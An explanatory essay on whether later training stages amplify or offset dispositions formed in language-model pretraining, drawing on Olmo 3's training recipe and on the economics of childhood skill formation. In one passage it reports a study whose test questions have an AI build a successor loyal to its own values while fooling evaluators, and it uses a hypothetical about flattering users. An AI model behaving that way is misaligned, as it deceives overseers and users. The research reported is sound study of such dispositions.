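# Do later training stages amplify or offset dispositions formed in pretraining?

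## What does each stage of training do, and what is a disposition?

A large language model takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Developers train these models in stages. During pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but is an unreliable assistant. Several shorter stages, together called post-training, then teach the model to answer questions, follow instructions, decline some requests and reason at length.

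Pretraining and post-training both affect how the finished model behaves. Suppose two base models differ in a tendency, such as how readily they flatter users, and both then go through identical post-training. The difference between them may grow, stay the same, shrink, or reverse. A developer who knows which to expect can decide whether to focus on the pretraining text or on correction afterwards. Economists face a similar problem with children's skills, and they use the term "dynamic complementarity" for cases where early investment raises the effect of later investment.

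### The stages, followed through one model

Most companies keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, settings and saved intermediate versions for every training stage of its Olmo 3 models (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). This makes the models convenient to study, even though stronger ones have appeared since. One of them, Olmo 3 7B Think, has 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, that training changes) and writes out its reasoning before it answers.

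Its pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens. About 76% came from web pages, 14% from academic PDFs and 7% from computer code, and most of the rest was mathematics. At each position in the text, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Nobody labels any passage as good or bad behaviour, but the text is selected. Filters removed spam and adult sites, and a classifier scored web pages for quality so that the best could appear up to seven times. The classifier's training examples of good text included conversations with chatbots.

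Midtraining keeps pretraining's objective but changes the data. Olmo 3's midtraining used 100 billion tokens. Synthetic mathematics and code made up a large part of them, and about 14% were example instructions and reasoning traces, the kind of material that post-training uses. The stage used less than 2% as many tokens as pretraining, yet the 7B model's average on a set of mathematics tests rose from 23.5 to 59.8. The model was then trained on another 50 billion tokens to handle long documents, and its mathematics average fell to 54.4.

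Next, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on about 2.3 million prompts paired with the desired answers, some 45 billion tokens in total. Other language models, mainly QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, wrote most of the answers. The model still learns by predicting tokens, but the tokens now come from an assistant's replies, so it learns to imitate that assistant.

Preference training uses comparisons between answers. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate model to predict which answers people prefer, then trains the language model to score well with it. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate model. Each of its 150,000 training items contains a prompt, a better answer and a worse one. DPO divides the current probability of each answer by its probability at the start of the stage, and adjusts the weights to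 increase this ratio for the better answer relative to the worse one. The contrast between the answers seems to matter more than the quality of the better one. When Ettinger and colleagues fine-tuned a development model on the better answers alone, its average over ten benchmarks fell from 70.3 to 64.5. Using DPO on the pairs instead raised it to 72.9.

The last stage is reinforcement learning (RL) with checkable rewards, in which the model trains on its own answers. It produces eight answers to each of roughly 105,000 prompts, and a program scores them by comparing a mathematical result with the known one, running code against tests, or checking that a reply obeyed the constraints in the prompt. (Open-ended chat can't be checked this way, so a second language model grades those answers between 0 and 1.) The direction of the update depends on each answer's reward minus the average for its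 group of eight. If two of the eight are right, they get +0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25, so the update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. RL of this kind therefore depends on earlier training, since it can only strengthen answers that the model already produces occasionally. Over 1,400 steps of 64 prompts each, the 7B model trained on about 717,000 of its own answers. These averaged more than 10,000 tokens each, for a total of over 7 billion tokens.

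*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for another open model, but the order is a convention. In *K2-Horizon*, the K2 Team (2026) describes training the largest model in its open family, which has 375 billion parameters. The team first trained five specialist copies by RL, then merged their weights into one model and finished with supervised fine-tuning. The amounts also vary. The counts for SmolLM3, a small open model, come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

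| Model | Pretraining tokens | Midtraining tokens, including long documents | Supervised fine-tuning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5.93 trillion | 150 billion | 45 billion |
| K2-Horizon 375B | 15.1 trillion | 1.9 trillion | 330 billion |
| SmolLM3 | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 37.5 billion (unique tokens, all post-training) |

### Capabilities and dispositions

A capability is something a model can do, such as solving a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. A disposition is how likely a model is to behave in a certain way in a given kind of situation. In one test question from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), an AI is assigned to design its own successor. It can build one that is faithful to the developers' specification, or one that is loyal to the AI's own values but appears to evaluators to meet the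 specification. Any model that can read the question can give either answer, but models differ in how often they give each, and that frequency reflects their disposition.

That frequency is the most common measure of a disposition. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 such questions with the help of another model, asked each in eight formats that included both orders of the two options, and reported the share of misaligned choices. They tested four base models of 6.9 billion parameters, whose training text differed only in what it contained about AI. On questions drawn from articles and similar sources, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned option 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding synthetic documents about misbehaving AI systems, about 1% of the training text, raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved ones lowered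 it to 9%. The documents concerned situations like those in the questions, so some of the effect could come from the models closely matching the documents. But on questions from textbooks, for which the team had generated no documents, the model trained with documents about well-behaved AI still chose the misaligned option only 6% of the time, against 40% for the model trained on ordinary text. A disposition can evidently change a lot with little effect on capabilities, since average scores on seven capability benchmarks fell by at most 4 percentage points.

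The measure is limited because choosing between two printed options in a single turn is very different from working for hours with real tools. A base model also has no settled character of its own. When told that it is an AI assistant, it predicts what such an assistant would do, and the percentages describe that prediction.

When a test isn't multiple choice, researchers score the text the model writes. To measure toxicity, for example, they sample many continuations of each prompt and score them with a separate classifier trained on comments that people have labelled. Each score, between 0 and 1, estimates how likely a reader is to find the text offensive. Researchers then report the average score or the share of continuations above a threshold such as 0.5. Classifier errors, such as rating a harmless passage as toxic because it quotes an insult, affect these results.

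A model's dispositions can also distort measurements of its capabilities. While choosing their midtraining data, Ettinger and colleagues tried including the special markers that show where each turn in a chat begins and ends. The resulting model scored 0 on a test of school arithmetic problems, compared with 49 for a model trained on the same data without the markers. Most of this drop occurred because the model had picked up the habit of putting the markers in its answers, which the scoring program could then no longer read.

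### One try or many

For tasks with a right answer, the standard measures are pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts does. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k. A problem it solves one time in twenty has a pass@1 of 5% and a pass@32 of 81%.

Pass@1 and pass@k can differ widely over a whole test. A model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half scores 50% on both measures. A model that solves every problem half the time also has a pass@1 of 50%, but its pass@32 is practically 100%. RL has much more room to improve the second model, which already solves every problem some of the time. Researchers therefore treat pass@k as a rough sign of what a model can do and pass@1 as a sign of what it does reliably. Training that raises pass@1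 without changing pass@k has made existing successes more frequent, which is closer to changing a disposition than to adding a capability.

A higher pass@32 after RL does not show that the model has gained a new capability, because the base model might have solved the same problems if given ten thousand attempts. When Ettinger and colleagues applied RL directly to the Olmo 3 base model, pass@32 on AIME problems also rose, and they concluded that RL "pushes the model beyond its initial capabilities". They may be right, but pass@32 could also rise because RL made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve. If the base model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, its pass@32 is only 3%. If RL raises that rate to one in twenty, pass@32 rises to 81%.

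### Measuring how far a model has moved

Two further quantities, KL divergence and log-odds, describe change. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is the sum, over all possible outcomes, of the outcome's probability under the first distribution times the natural logarithm of the ratio of its first probability to its second. The log-odds of an event with probability p is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which is 0 at 50%, −2.2 at 10% and −4.6 at 1%.

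Suppose model A picks a misaligned option 50% of the time before post-training and 10% after. The KL divergence of the later distribution from the earlier one is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or about 0.37. (It would be zero if nothing had changed, and swapping the two distributions generally gives a different number.) If the same training takes model B from 10% to 1%, its KL divergence is only about 0.07, even though the behaviour is now ten times rarer. The gap between the models shrinks from 40 to 9 percentage points but grows slightly in log-odds, from 2.2 to 2.4. Whether post-training narrowed the difference therefore depends on the scale. Both scales are valid, since percentage points show how many incidents to expect and log-odds help compare changes in common and rare behaviour.

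A penalty on KL divergence can also be used during training to discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. DPO has such a penalty built in, with a setting that controls its strength. Ettinger and colleagues left the penalty out of Olmo 3's RL stage, as several other recent recipes do, because omitting it permits larger changes and did not make training unstable. Two post-training stages of the same model can therefore differ considerably in how strongly they keep it close to its starting point.

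### Two opposed pictures

Post-training can clearly shift behaviour a great deal with little data, but models seem to have dispositions before it begins. The 7B reasoning model in the Olmo 3 family scored 65.8 on a set of safety tests after supervised fine-tuning. A second round of fine-tuning from that point, on 3.4 billion tokens of ordinary assistant answers, produced a version that scored 89.5. However, the base models of Tice and colleagues ranged from 9% to 51% before any post-training, which is hard to reconcile with the common view that pretraining provides knowledge and skill but no particular character. Olmo 3's base model had already been trained on chatbot-like text, which came through the quality classifier, and on example instructions in midtraining.

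A rival view is that post-training is a thin layer over a fixed core. One version, the superficial alignment hypothesis, holds that pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability, and that later stages mainly select a style of answering. The token counts make this view look plausible, as does some evidence of shallow alignment, meaning that safety training mostly alters the first few tokens of a reply. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, objects to a strong form of the view, that fine-tuning is a removable filter. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so there is no separate layer to remove. This objection is sound, but a change to shared weights can still be small or easy to undo. Token counts are also weak evidence, because Olmo 3 gained a lot of mathematical ability from a midtraining stage one-sixtieth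 the length of pretraining.

Neither picture can be assumed from the start, because most of the evidence for each comes from varying only pretraining or only post-training. Comparing base models shows that pretraining leaves differences, but not what happens to them later. Post-training one base model in two ways shows that the later stages are powerful, but another base model might have ended up somewhere else. To learn whether later stages amplify or offset a difference, researchers have to take base models that differ in a known way, give them the same post-training, and measure the gap before and after.

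## What does the economics of skill formation say about early and late investment?

Gaps in ability between richer and poorer children open before school age and then stay roughly constant through the school years. To narrow them, we need to know whether good schooling makes up for a poor start or mostly benefits children who had a good one. Older economic models could not answer this question because they treated childhood as a single period, in which a dollar spent at age 3 had the same effect as a dollar spent at age 15. *The Technology of Skill Formation* (Cunha and Heckman, 2007) splits childhood into stages, and much of the later research builds on its model.

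### The model

At age t a child has a stock of skill, θₜ. Skill here includes cognitive ability and also noncognitive traits such as patience and self-control. The stock one period later is

θₜ₊₁ = fₜ(h, θₜ, Iₜ)

where h stands for the parents' own traits, such as their education, and Iₜ for investment in the child at that age. Investment covers whatever time, money or teaching the child receives. More of it always produces more skill, though each extra unit adds less than the one before. The function f has a subscript because it can differ from one stage of childhood to the next.

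Self-productivity means that ∂f/∂θ > 0. Given the same investment, a child with more skill now will have more skill in the next period, so part of an early advantage carries over. Dynamic complementarity means that ∂²f/∂θ∂I > 0, so a child with more skill now gains more from each extra unit of investment.

Knowing that skill and investment are complements isn't enough to predict whether an early gap in skill between two children will widen. That also depends on how much of the gap carries over and how much investment both children get. As an invented example, suppose next period's skill is 0.5θ + I + 0.1θI, where θ is current skill and I is investment. If the children's skills are 10 units apart and both receive the same investment, the gap becomes 10 × (0.5 + 0.1I). It shrinks to 7 with an investment of 2, stays at 10 with 5, and grows to 13 with 8, even though the complementarity is 0.1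 in all three cases.

Skill at any age is the result of all earlier investments. One age is a sensitive period compared with another if slightly more investment at that age would raise later skill by more than the same increase at the other age, with all inputs at the same level. An age is a critical period if more investment at that age would raise later skill and more investment at any other age would have no effect. Cunha and Heckman give the example of a child born with a cataract, who will be blind in that eye unless surgeons remove the cataract within the first year. Accents look more like an example of a sensitive period, because people can learn a second language at any age, but on average only those who learn it before 12 speak it without an accent.

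### How easily can late investment replace early investment?

Cunha and Heckman then reduce childhood to two periods, with early investment I₁ and late investment I₂. Leaving aside the parents' traits and the child's skill at birth, adult skill is

[γ I₁^φ + (1 − γ) I₂^φ]^(1/φ)

Economists call this a CES function, for "constant elasticity of substitution". The share parameter γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives the weight of early investment, including whatever it adds by making late investment more productive. The substitution parameter φ is at most 1. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − φ), measures how easily one investment replaces the other.

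When φ is 1, early and late investment are perfect substitutes, and adult skill is their weighted average. If γ is also one half, only total investment matters, not its timing. As φ falls towards minus infinity, adult skill approaches the smaller of the two investments, so any extra investment in the other period is wasted.

Suppose that γ is one half, that a child received an early investment of 1, and that the target for adult skill is 4. The late investment needed to reach it depends on φ:

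| φ | Elasticity of substitution | Late investment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | infinite | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0 | 1 | 16 |
| −1 | 0.5 | no amount is enough |

In the second row, for instance, (½ + ½√I₂)² must equal 4, so √I₂ is 3 and I₂ is 9. At φ = 0 the formula becomes √(I₁ × I₂). At φ = −1 it becomes 2/(1 + 1/I₂), which approaches 2 as late investment grows but never exceeds it. Every negative φ limits what late investment can achieve in this way. When φ is zero or above, it is possible to make up for early neglect, though it may take a very large late investment.

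Early investment raises the return to late investment at every φ below 1, including values at which late investment can make up for a poor start. At φ = 0.5, raising late investment from 1 to 4 adds 1.25 units of skill for a child whose early investment was 1, and 1.75 for a child whose early investment was 4. The two investments are complements, but the first child can still reach any skill target with enough late investment.

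For a parent who can borrow freely at an interest rate r, and who plans before the child is born, the best ratio of early to late investment is

I₁/I₂ = [γ / ((1 − γ)(1 + r))]^(1/(1 − φ))

The interest rate matters because money not spent early earns interest until it is needed. With no interest and γ at two thirds, the best ratio of early to late investment is 4 when φ is 0.5, 2 when φ is 0 and about 1.4 when φ is −1. It approaches 1 as φ falls further. At φ = 1 the formula no longer applies, and the whole budget should go to whichever period yields more per dollar. Strong complementarity is therefore a reason to spread investment evenly and to follow up what was done early. But it also makes later investment less effective for a teenager whose early years went badly. In the extreme case extra investment produces nothing, and Cunha and Heckman accept that compensating for early disadvantage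 would then be inefficient.

They don't think real children are that extreme. Using a version of the model estimated from survey data, they simulated the lives of children whose mothers were in the bottom tenth for skills. Without any programme, 41% finished high school. A preschool programme with no follow-up raised this to 66%. Investing heavily, but only in adolescence, raised it to 64% and cost over 35% more. When they spread the adolescent programme's budget over all of childhood, 91% finished high school and 38% enrolled in college, compared with 12%. These numbers depend on the estimated complementarity, so they illustrate how much it could matter but aren't separate evidence that it exists.

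### The three parts of dynamic complementarity

For an early investment to raise the return to a later one, several things have to go right in between. Heckman, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Complementarity*, write the effect as a product of three terms:

productivity of the early investment × carry-over × static complementarity

Productivity is the skill that the early investment produces at the time. Carry-over is the share of that skill still present when the later investment arrives, and it can exceed 1 if skills grow by themselves. Static complementarity is the amount that each unit of skill the child has at that point adds to the return on the later investment. If an early lesson adds 2 units of skill, half of this lasts, and each unit adds 0.1 to the return on a later lesson, then the early lesson raises that return by 2 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.1. If only a tenth lasts, the increase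 is 0.02. The effect of an early investment on the later level of skill depends only on productivity and carry-over, so a child can stay ahead for years because of early lessons without learning any faster.

Heckman and colleagues looked for dynamic complementarity in data from China REACH, a programme of home visits in Huachi county, one of the poorest parts of China. The trial covered over 1,500 young children in 111 villages, with one village in each matched pair chosen at random to receive the visits. Each week a trained visitor, usually with about as much schooling as the mothers, spent an hour showing the child's caregiver how to teach through games, songs and stories. The visitor also recorded whether the child could do that week's tasks.

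The visits began in September 2015, when the children were between 6 and 25 months old, and the lesson depended only on the child's age. A child who was 20 months old at the start missed the lessons meant for younger children, but then had the same lessons at the same ages as children who had started younger. The two groups had similar parents and homes, so they differed mainly in how much early investment they received.

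The language tasks came in eleven levels, from listening to a caregiver's sounds up to explaining what household objects are for. Tasks within a level were nearly identical, so the team could count how many tries a child needed before the first success. The table compares children who skipped no language levels with children who joined at level 6 and had missed 44 tasks. "Low ability" means a child passed fewer than 20% of the tasks in the first three months after joining.

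| Language level | All children, full programme | All children, joined at level 6 | Low ability, full programme | Low ability, joined at level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.49 | 2.52 | 4.34 | 4.75 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 2.37 | 2.49 | 4.07 |
| 9 | 1.50 | 1.69 | 1.66 | 2.11 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.45 | 1.23 | 1.89 |
| 11 | 1.35 | 1.70 | 1.64 | 2.58 |

Across all children, the difference was clear at level 11, weaker at levels 8 and 9, and indistinguishable from chance at levels 7 and 10. Among low-ability children, it was large from level 8 onwards. Cognitive tasks showed a similar pattern at most levels. Fine motor tasks showed almost no difference, but late starters had missed only eight of them.

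Heckman and colleagues conclude that dynamic complementarity exists for children of low and normal ability but not for those of high ability, who had passed more than 80% of their first tasks. They attribute this to high-ability children mostly knowing the material when they reached each level. If so, the tasks may have been too easy to reveal any complementarity in this group, because a child who succeeds on the first try has no room to improve.

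Complementarity helped the weakest children most, even though it is often summed up as "skill begets skill". Weak children who got early lessons gained more from later lessons than weak children who didn't, so as a group they narrowed the gap with other children but never closed it. Whether complementarity between investments widens or narrows inequality depends on who receives the early investment.

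Counting tries is an imperfect way to measure the speed of learning. Suppose a child passes a task once skill reaches 10, and every lesson adds 2. A child who starts at 4 passes after three lessons and one who starts at 6 passes after two, even though both learn at the same speed. Early starters in China REACH were more likely to pass the first task of a level, so some of their advantage in the table was probably a head start rather than faster learning. The paper treats those first-task results as evidence about levels of knowledge. *Conceptual and Empirical Understanding of the Dynamics of Skill Formation* (Heckman, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the same research, presents them as a test of dynamic complementarity, which shows how easily levels of knowledge and speed of learning are confused.

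The 2025 paper also tests complementarity more directly, by estimating how much one extra lesson raised the chance of passing at the end of a level, and whether this effect was greater for children who had done well at the end of the previous level. The effect was greater for those children when all the language levels were pooled. At single levels, the relationship had the expected direction but was sometimes too weak to distinguish from zero. Pooling also assumes that the levels measure the same skill, which the paper's own statistical tests reject. The evidence for complementarity in China REACH is therefore decent, but less clear than the trial's design would suggest.

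### Do character traits respond differently from cognitive skills?

*Estimating the Technology of Cognitive and Noncognitive Skill Formation* (Cunha, Heckman and Schennach, 2010) provides the best-known estimates of the substitution parameter. It uses data on 2,207 firstborn white children from a long-running American survey, which assessed the children every two years and asked about things like the number of books at home and how often the mother read aloud. It divides childhood into a first stage, up to about age 5 or 6, and a second, up to 13 or 14.

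For cognitive skills, they estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.4 in the first stage and 0.45 in the second. For noncognitive skills, the estimates were 0.68 and 0.66, which are statistically indistinguishable. This elasticity measures how well current investment can replace skill that the child lacks at that age, so it can't be used directly in the two-period formula. Roughly, though, 2.4 corresponds to a φ of about 0.6 and 0.45 to a φ of about −1.2. Cognitive deficits are fairly easy to make up in young children but very hard to make up in older ones. Noncognitive deficits are difficult to make up at either stage, though in older children they are less difficult than cognitive ones.

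Investment also became less productive with age. Its weight in producing cognitive skill fell from about 0.26 in the first stage to 0.045 in the second, and its weight in producing noncognitive skill fell from about 0.21 to 0.10. Self-productivity rose with age for both kinds of skill, meaning that older children's skills depended more on the skills they already had.

Cunha and colleagues concluded from this that programmes for disadvantaged adolescents should concentrate on noncognitive skills. They also found that the best way to maximise total schooling on a fixed budget was to invest more in the early years of disadvantaged children than in those of advantaged ones. The best plan for reducing crime, which depends more on noncognitive traits, put less emphasis on the early years. When they left noncognitive skills out of the model, the result for early investment reversed, and advantaged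 children received the larger share. Conclusions about who should get early investment can therefore depend on which traits researchers measure.

Measurement quality mattered about as much. Only around 54% of the variation in the cognitive measures, and under 40% in the noncognitive ones, reflected the underlying skill, and the rest was noise. Without a correction for this noise, early investment appeared to have no effect on later outcomes. The corrections rest on assumptions about how the errors behave and what drives parents' decisions, so the estimates are more fragile than their reported precision suggests.

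### Evidence from real policies

The cleanest test would assign children at random to four groups: early programme only, late programme only, both, and neither. The programmes show dynamic complementarity if the late one benefits children who had the early one more than it benefits those who didn't. Heckman and colleagues mention two trials that randomised children more than once. Campbell and Ramey reported evidence of dynamic complementarity in 1994, but Meghir and co-workers applied the idea to another programme in 2023 and found none.

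Such trials are rare, so economists also study policy changes that happened to create similar conditions. Johnson and Jackson (2017), in *Reducing Inequality Through Dynamic Complementarity*, used two from the United States. Head Start, a federal preschool programme for poor children that also provides health care and meals, reached different counties in different years after 1964. From the early 1970s, courts ordered many states to change how they funded schools, which raised spending in some districts more than in others. Some children therefore had Head Start and then well-funded schools, while others had only one or neither. Johnson and Jackson followed people born between 1950 and 1976 into adulthood.

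On average, an extra $1,000 of Head Start spending per poor four-year-old in the county raised poor children's eventual schooling by 0.096 years and their adult wages by 1.9%. In districts where school spending was at the 75th percentile, the same increase raised schooling by 0.22 years and wages by 5.6%. Similarly, a 10% rise in school spending had little effect on poor children with no earlier Head Start, but it added 0.35 years of schooling and 13% to earnings where Head Start spending had been high. Comparisons between siblings gave similar results, and the published version, Johnson and Jackson (2019), reports the same pattern.

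These results could reflect something else that improved in the same places at the same time. Children whose families were not poor enough to qualify for Head Start offer a partial check. They also benefited from higher school spending, but their benefit did not depend on the level of Head Start spending. The complementarity could also work through classmates rather than only within each child. If preschool leaves fewer pupils struggling or disruptive, teachers can do more with the whole class, so a child may gain from classmates' early education as well as their own.

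*Intergenerational Human Capital Impacts and Complementarities in Kenya* draws on an experiment in which some parents had received extra deworming treatment as schoolchildren. Their own school-age children scored 0.26 standard deviations higher on cognitive tests, but only before Covid closed the schools. The researchers interpret this as evidence that a better home and a working school are complements, meaning that the benefit of one depends on having the other.

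Evidence from Denmark points in the opposite direction. Rossin-Slater and Wüst studied children who had access to preschool, some of whom had also had access to home visits by nurses as infants. The two programmes were substitutes in the strong sense that access to the nurse visits reduced the benefit of preschool.

The two-period formula above can't produce this result, because in it early investment raises the return to late investment when φ is below 1, leaves it unchanged when φ is 1, and never lowers it. A negative effect requires adding diminishing returns to total investment, which Cunha and Heckman's more general model allows. Such an effect is plausible if both programmes did the same job, such as protecting poor children's health, and the nurses had already done most of it.

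Age may also explain part of the conflict. Heckman and colleagues cite a review by Heckman and Mosso in which skill and investment appear to be substitutes at early ages and become complements later. The Danish programmes served infants and preschool children, while the American ones served preschool and school-age children. A few studies from different countries and decades can't show whether the cause is age, the content of the programmes or something else, but they make it doubtful that early and late investments are always complements.

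### Fadeout

The effects of early programmes on test scores often shrink after the programmes end, a pattern researchers call fadeout. Minority children, for instance, lost ground after leaving Head Start. Cunha and Heckman attribute this to complementarity, since many of these children returned to poor surroundings and received little further investment. The economist Gary Becker had offered a different explanation, that parents spend less on a child once the government spends more.

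Schools can also contribute to fadeout. Johnson and Jackson suggest that teachers aim their lessons at a certain starting level. In a poorly funded school that aims low, children from Head Start may sit through things they already know while their classmates catch up. Children can also catch up through learning outside any programme. In China REACH, children in the villages without visits improved on every language item over twelve months. Heckman and colleagues consider this a possible cause of fadeout but did not test it.

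Some fadeout would occur even without any of this, because small losses compound. Heckman and colleagues estimated how strongly success at the end of one language level carried over to the end of the next, with values between 0.60 and 0.91. Multiplying the values for levels 7 to 11 gives about 0.2, so about a fifth of a difference present at the end of level 6 would remain at the end of level 11.

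An intervention's effect on one measure can fade while its effect on another lasts. The Perry Preschool Program, a randomised American experiment, raised participants' IQs only temporarily, but at age 40 they worked more and had committed fewer crimes than the control group. Cunha and Heckman suggest two possible explanations. The programme may have built noncognitive skills directly, or the temporary gain in cognitive skill may have helped children develop noncognitive skills before it faded.

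### The problem of scale

Another objection to most of this research is that test scores have no natural unit. Nobody knows whether moving from 20 to 30 points is as large an improvement as moving from 70 to 80. Cunha and colleagues write, "Any monotonic function of a test score is a valid test score." Scores can therefore be rescaled in any way that keeps children in the same order, and some rescalings change the conclusions about early and late investment.

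When φ is 0 and γ is one half, the formula gives skill as √(I₁ × I₂). Raising late investment from 1 to 4 then raises skill from 1 to 2 for a child with an early investment of 1, and from 2 to 4 for a child with an early investment of 4. The second child gains twice as much, which looks like complementarity. If test scores are the logarithm of skill, both children gain 0.69 and there is no complementarity. If scores are −1/skill, which still ranks the children in the same order, the first gains 0.5 and the second 0.25, so early and late investment look like substitutes, even though the children's skills are the same in all three cases.

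Fadeout has the same weakness, because a gap can shrink on one scale and grow on another. A scale may also measure different things over time. In China REACH, passing rates dropped whenever children moved up a level, and the team rejected the idea of a single scale for language or for cognitive skill, though not for fine motor skill. They argue that new skills appear at each stage, so tests with the same name at ages 3 and 8 may measure different abilities. Some apparent fadeout could then come from comparing different abilities.

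One remedy is to tie scores to an outcome with real units. Cunha and colleagues converted theirs into the years of schooling that a child with a given score could be expected to complete. This helps, but their estimates changed with the outcome they chose, and a year of high school may not be worth the same as a year of university. The China REACH team avoided test points by counting tries at identical tasks, but that method introduces the head-start problem.

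Some findings hold on any scale. If late investment does nothing for children without early investment and clearly helps children with it, rescaling the outcome cannot turn the zero effect into a gain. Johnson and Jackson's finding that extra school spending did little for poor children without Head Start comes close to this, and their outcomes were years of schooling and wages. Their study is therefore better evidence of complementarity than most comparisons of test scores, where both groups usually improve and researchers must compare the sizes of the gains. The full four-way comparison is easier to run with language models than with children, because a developer can train copies that differ only in their early stage, their late stage or both.

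## How can amplifying and offsetting be told apart in a trained model?

The economists' model can be applied to training by analogy. The stock of skill corresponds to a capability or disposition, early investment to the data and compute used in pretraining, and late investment to post-training. The parents' traits correspond roughly to the model's size and architecture, which affect every stage. Carry-over is the share of a difference made in pretraining that remains after post-training. Dynamic complementarity means that a change to pretraining makes the same post-training more effective. Nobody appears to have applied the economists' equations to language models or estimated a substitution parameter for them. The analogy mainly helps to separate questions that are easy to confuse.

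### Three questions about four numbers

Suppose model A flatters users in 40% of test conversations before post-training and 20% after. Model B, which had different pretraining data, goes from 10% to 5%. Post-training reduced flattery in both models, but A still flatters users more often than B. Measured in percentage points, the effect of post-training also depended on pretraining, because the rate fell by 20 points in A and only 5 in B.

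If A had instead gone from 40% to 35%, post-training would have lowered the behaviour by 5 points in both models without changing the gap between them. If both models had ended at 5%, the gap would have disappeared. Someone who tests only the finished models sees 20% and 5%, and can't tell whether post-training narrowed a wider gap or created a new one.

To find out whether the effect of post-training depends on pretraining, an experiment needs the same four-way comparison as a trial of childhood programmes, with one cell for each combination of early and late treatment. Write Y(e, l) for the rate of the behaviour, where e is 1 for A's pretraining and 0 for B's, and l is 1 with post-training and 0 without it. The difference in differences is

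D = [Y(1,1) − Y(1,0)] − [Y(0,1) − Y(0,0)]

In the example, D = (20 − 40) − (5 − 10) = −15 points. Reordering the terms gives the gap after post-training minus the gap before it, 15 − 30. So on any one scale, asking whether post-training had more effect on A than on B is the same as asking whether it changed the gap. Since A started higher, a positive D would mean that post-training amplified the gap, and the negative D here means that it offset part of it. If D were −30, the gap would have closed, and if D were lower still, the gap would have reversed.

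D is noisy because it combines the errors in four rates. With 1,000 independent test conversations in each cell, the 95% margin of error in this example is about 4.5 points. With 100, it is about 14 points, nearly as large as D.

### Running the experiment

Economists can rarely fill all four cells properly. Almond and Mazumder (2013) point out in *Fetal Origins and Parental Responses* that a convincing test needs chance variation in both the child's early skills and the later investment, which they compare to asking for lightning to strike twice. They criticise a study by Aizer and Cunha on these grounds. The study found that infants with higher developmental scores at eight months gained more from wider access to preschool. The change in access was arguably as good as random, but the infants' scores were not. Healthier infants may score higher and also get more out of preschool, in which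 case early skill itself would not explain the larger gains.

Researchers face the same problem if they give identical post-training to base models from two companies. The models differ in size, data and much else, so researchers can't show that any single feature of pretraining caused a difference in how the models respond.

Psychologists can randomise people twice if the learning is brief. In one experiment in *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), 1,027 people learned to sort objects by their features. Each person was randomly assigned to learn either a simple or a complex rule first, and to receive later training that either went from simple to complex or followed no curriculum. Developers can likewise randomise both stages of a model's training, and because they can copy a base model exactly, they can compare late treatments on identical models.

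The early stage is harder to study because pretraining is expensive and most experiments have only one run per condition. Two runs on the same data can still behave somewhat differently, so part of any gap between two base models may be due to chance. The condition without post-training is also hard to measure, since a base model may not answer the question at all. Giving every copy the same basic instruction training, and adding the correction under study to only some of them, often works better.

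In *Front-Loading Reasoning*, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) used nearly the full design to study a capability. They pretrained four 8-billion-parameter models on 1 trillion tokens each. One saw no special reasoning data. For the other three, a fifth of the mixture was questions and answers in subjects such as mathematics, code and science. These came from a large, varied set for one model, a small, high-quality set for another, and both sets for the third. They then fine-tuned the models on several reasoning datasets and applied RL to two of the models.

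After pretraining, the three models trained with reasoning data led the baseline by about 8 points on average. After fine-tuning, they led by 9.3 points, and after RL, the model trained on both sets led by nearly 19. Akter and colleagues conclude that the early advantage widens at every stage of post-training.

Those three figures aren't directly comparable, because the tests became harder after pretraining and the last figure compares the baseline with a single strong model instead of the average of three. Four tests were used at both the beginning and the end. The strong model's lead over the baseline shrank from 25 points to 12 on the two mathematics tests and grew from 7 to 26 on the two tests of general and professional knowledge. The same post-training therefore seems to have offset one early difference and amplified another. This comparison is rough, because the team gave the base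 models worked examples in the prompt and used different testing software later.

A better comparison within the same paper keeps the tests fixed and varies the fine-tuning data.

| Pretraining | Fine-tuned on large, mixed-quality data | Fine-tuned on small, high-quality data |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning data | 25.0 | 29.9 |
| Reasoning data (average of three models) | 31.4 | 45.0 |

The 25.0 is calculated from the published averages, assuming that the baseline's average covers the same three fine-tuning sets as the other models' average. Switching to high-quality data added about 5 points for the baseline and 13.6 for the other models, so D is about 8.7 points. This is fairly good evidence that reasoning data in pretraining increased the benefit of good fine-tuning data. However, two of the three models had already seen the high-quality examples during pretraining, so some of the benefit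 could come from repetition.

Akter and colleagues also tested whether the baseline could catch up with twice as much fine-tuning data. Its average reached 34.0, still below the 37.3 scored by the weakest of the other three. They take this as proof that fine-tuning can't compensate for a weak foundation, but one doubling is weak evidence for that. In the economists' two-period example, making up for a poor start took at least 7 units of late investment, and for some values of the substitution parameter no amount was enough, so a test at 2 units would have failed in every case.

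### Percentage points, ratios or odds

Whether post-training narrowed the gap between models A and B again depends on the scale.

| Measure of the gap | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 30 | 15 |
| Ratio of rates | 4 | 4 |
| Odds ratio | 6 | 4.75 |

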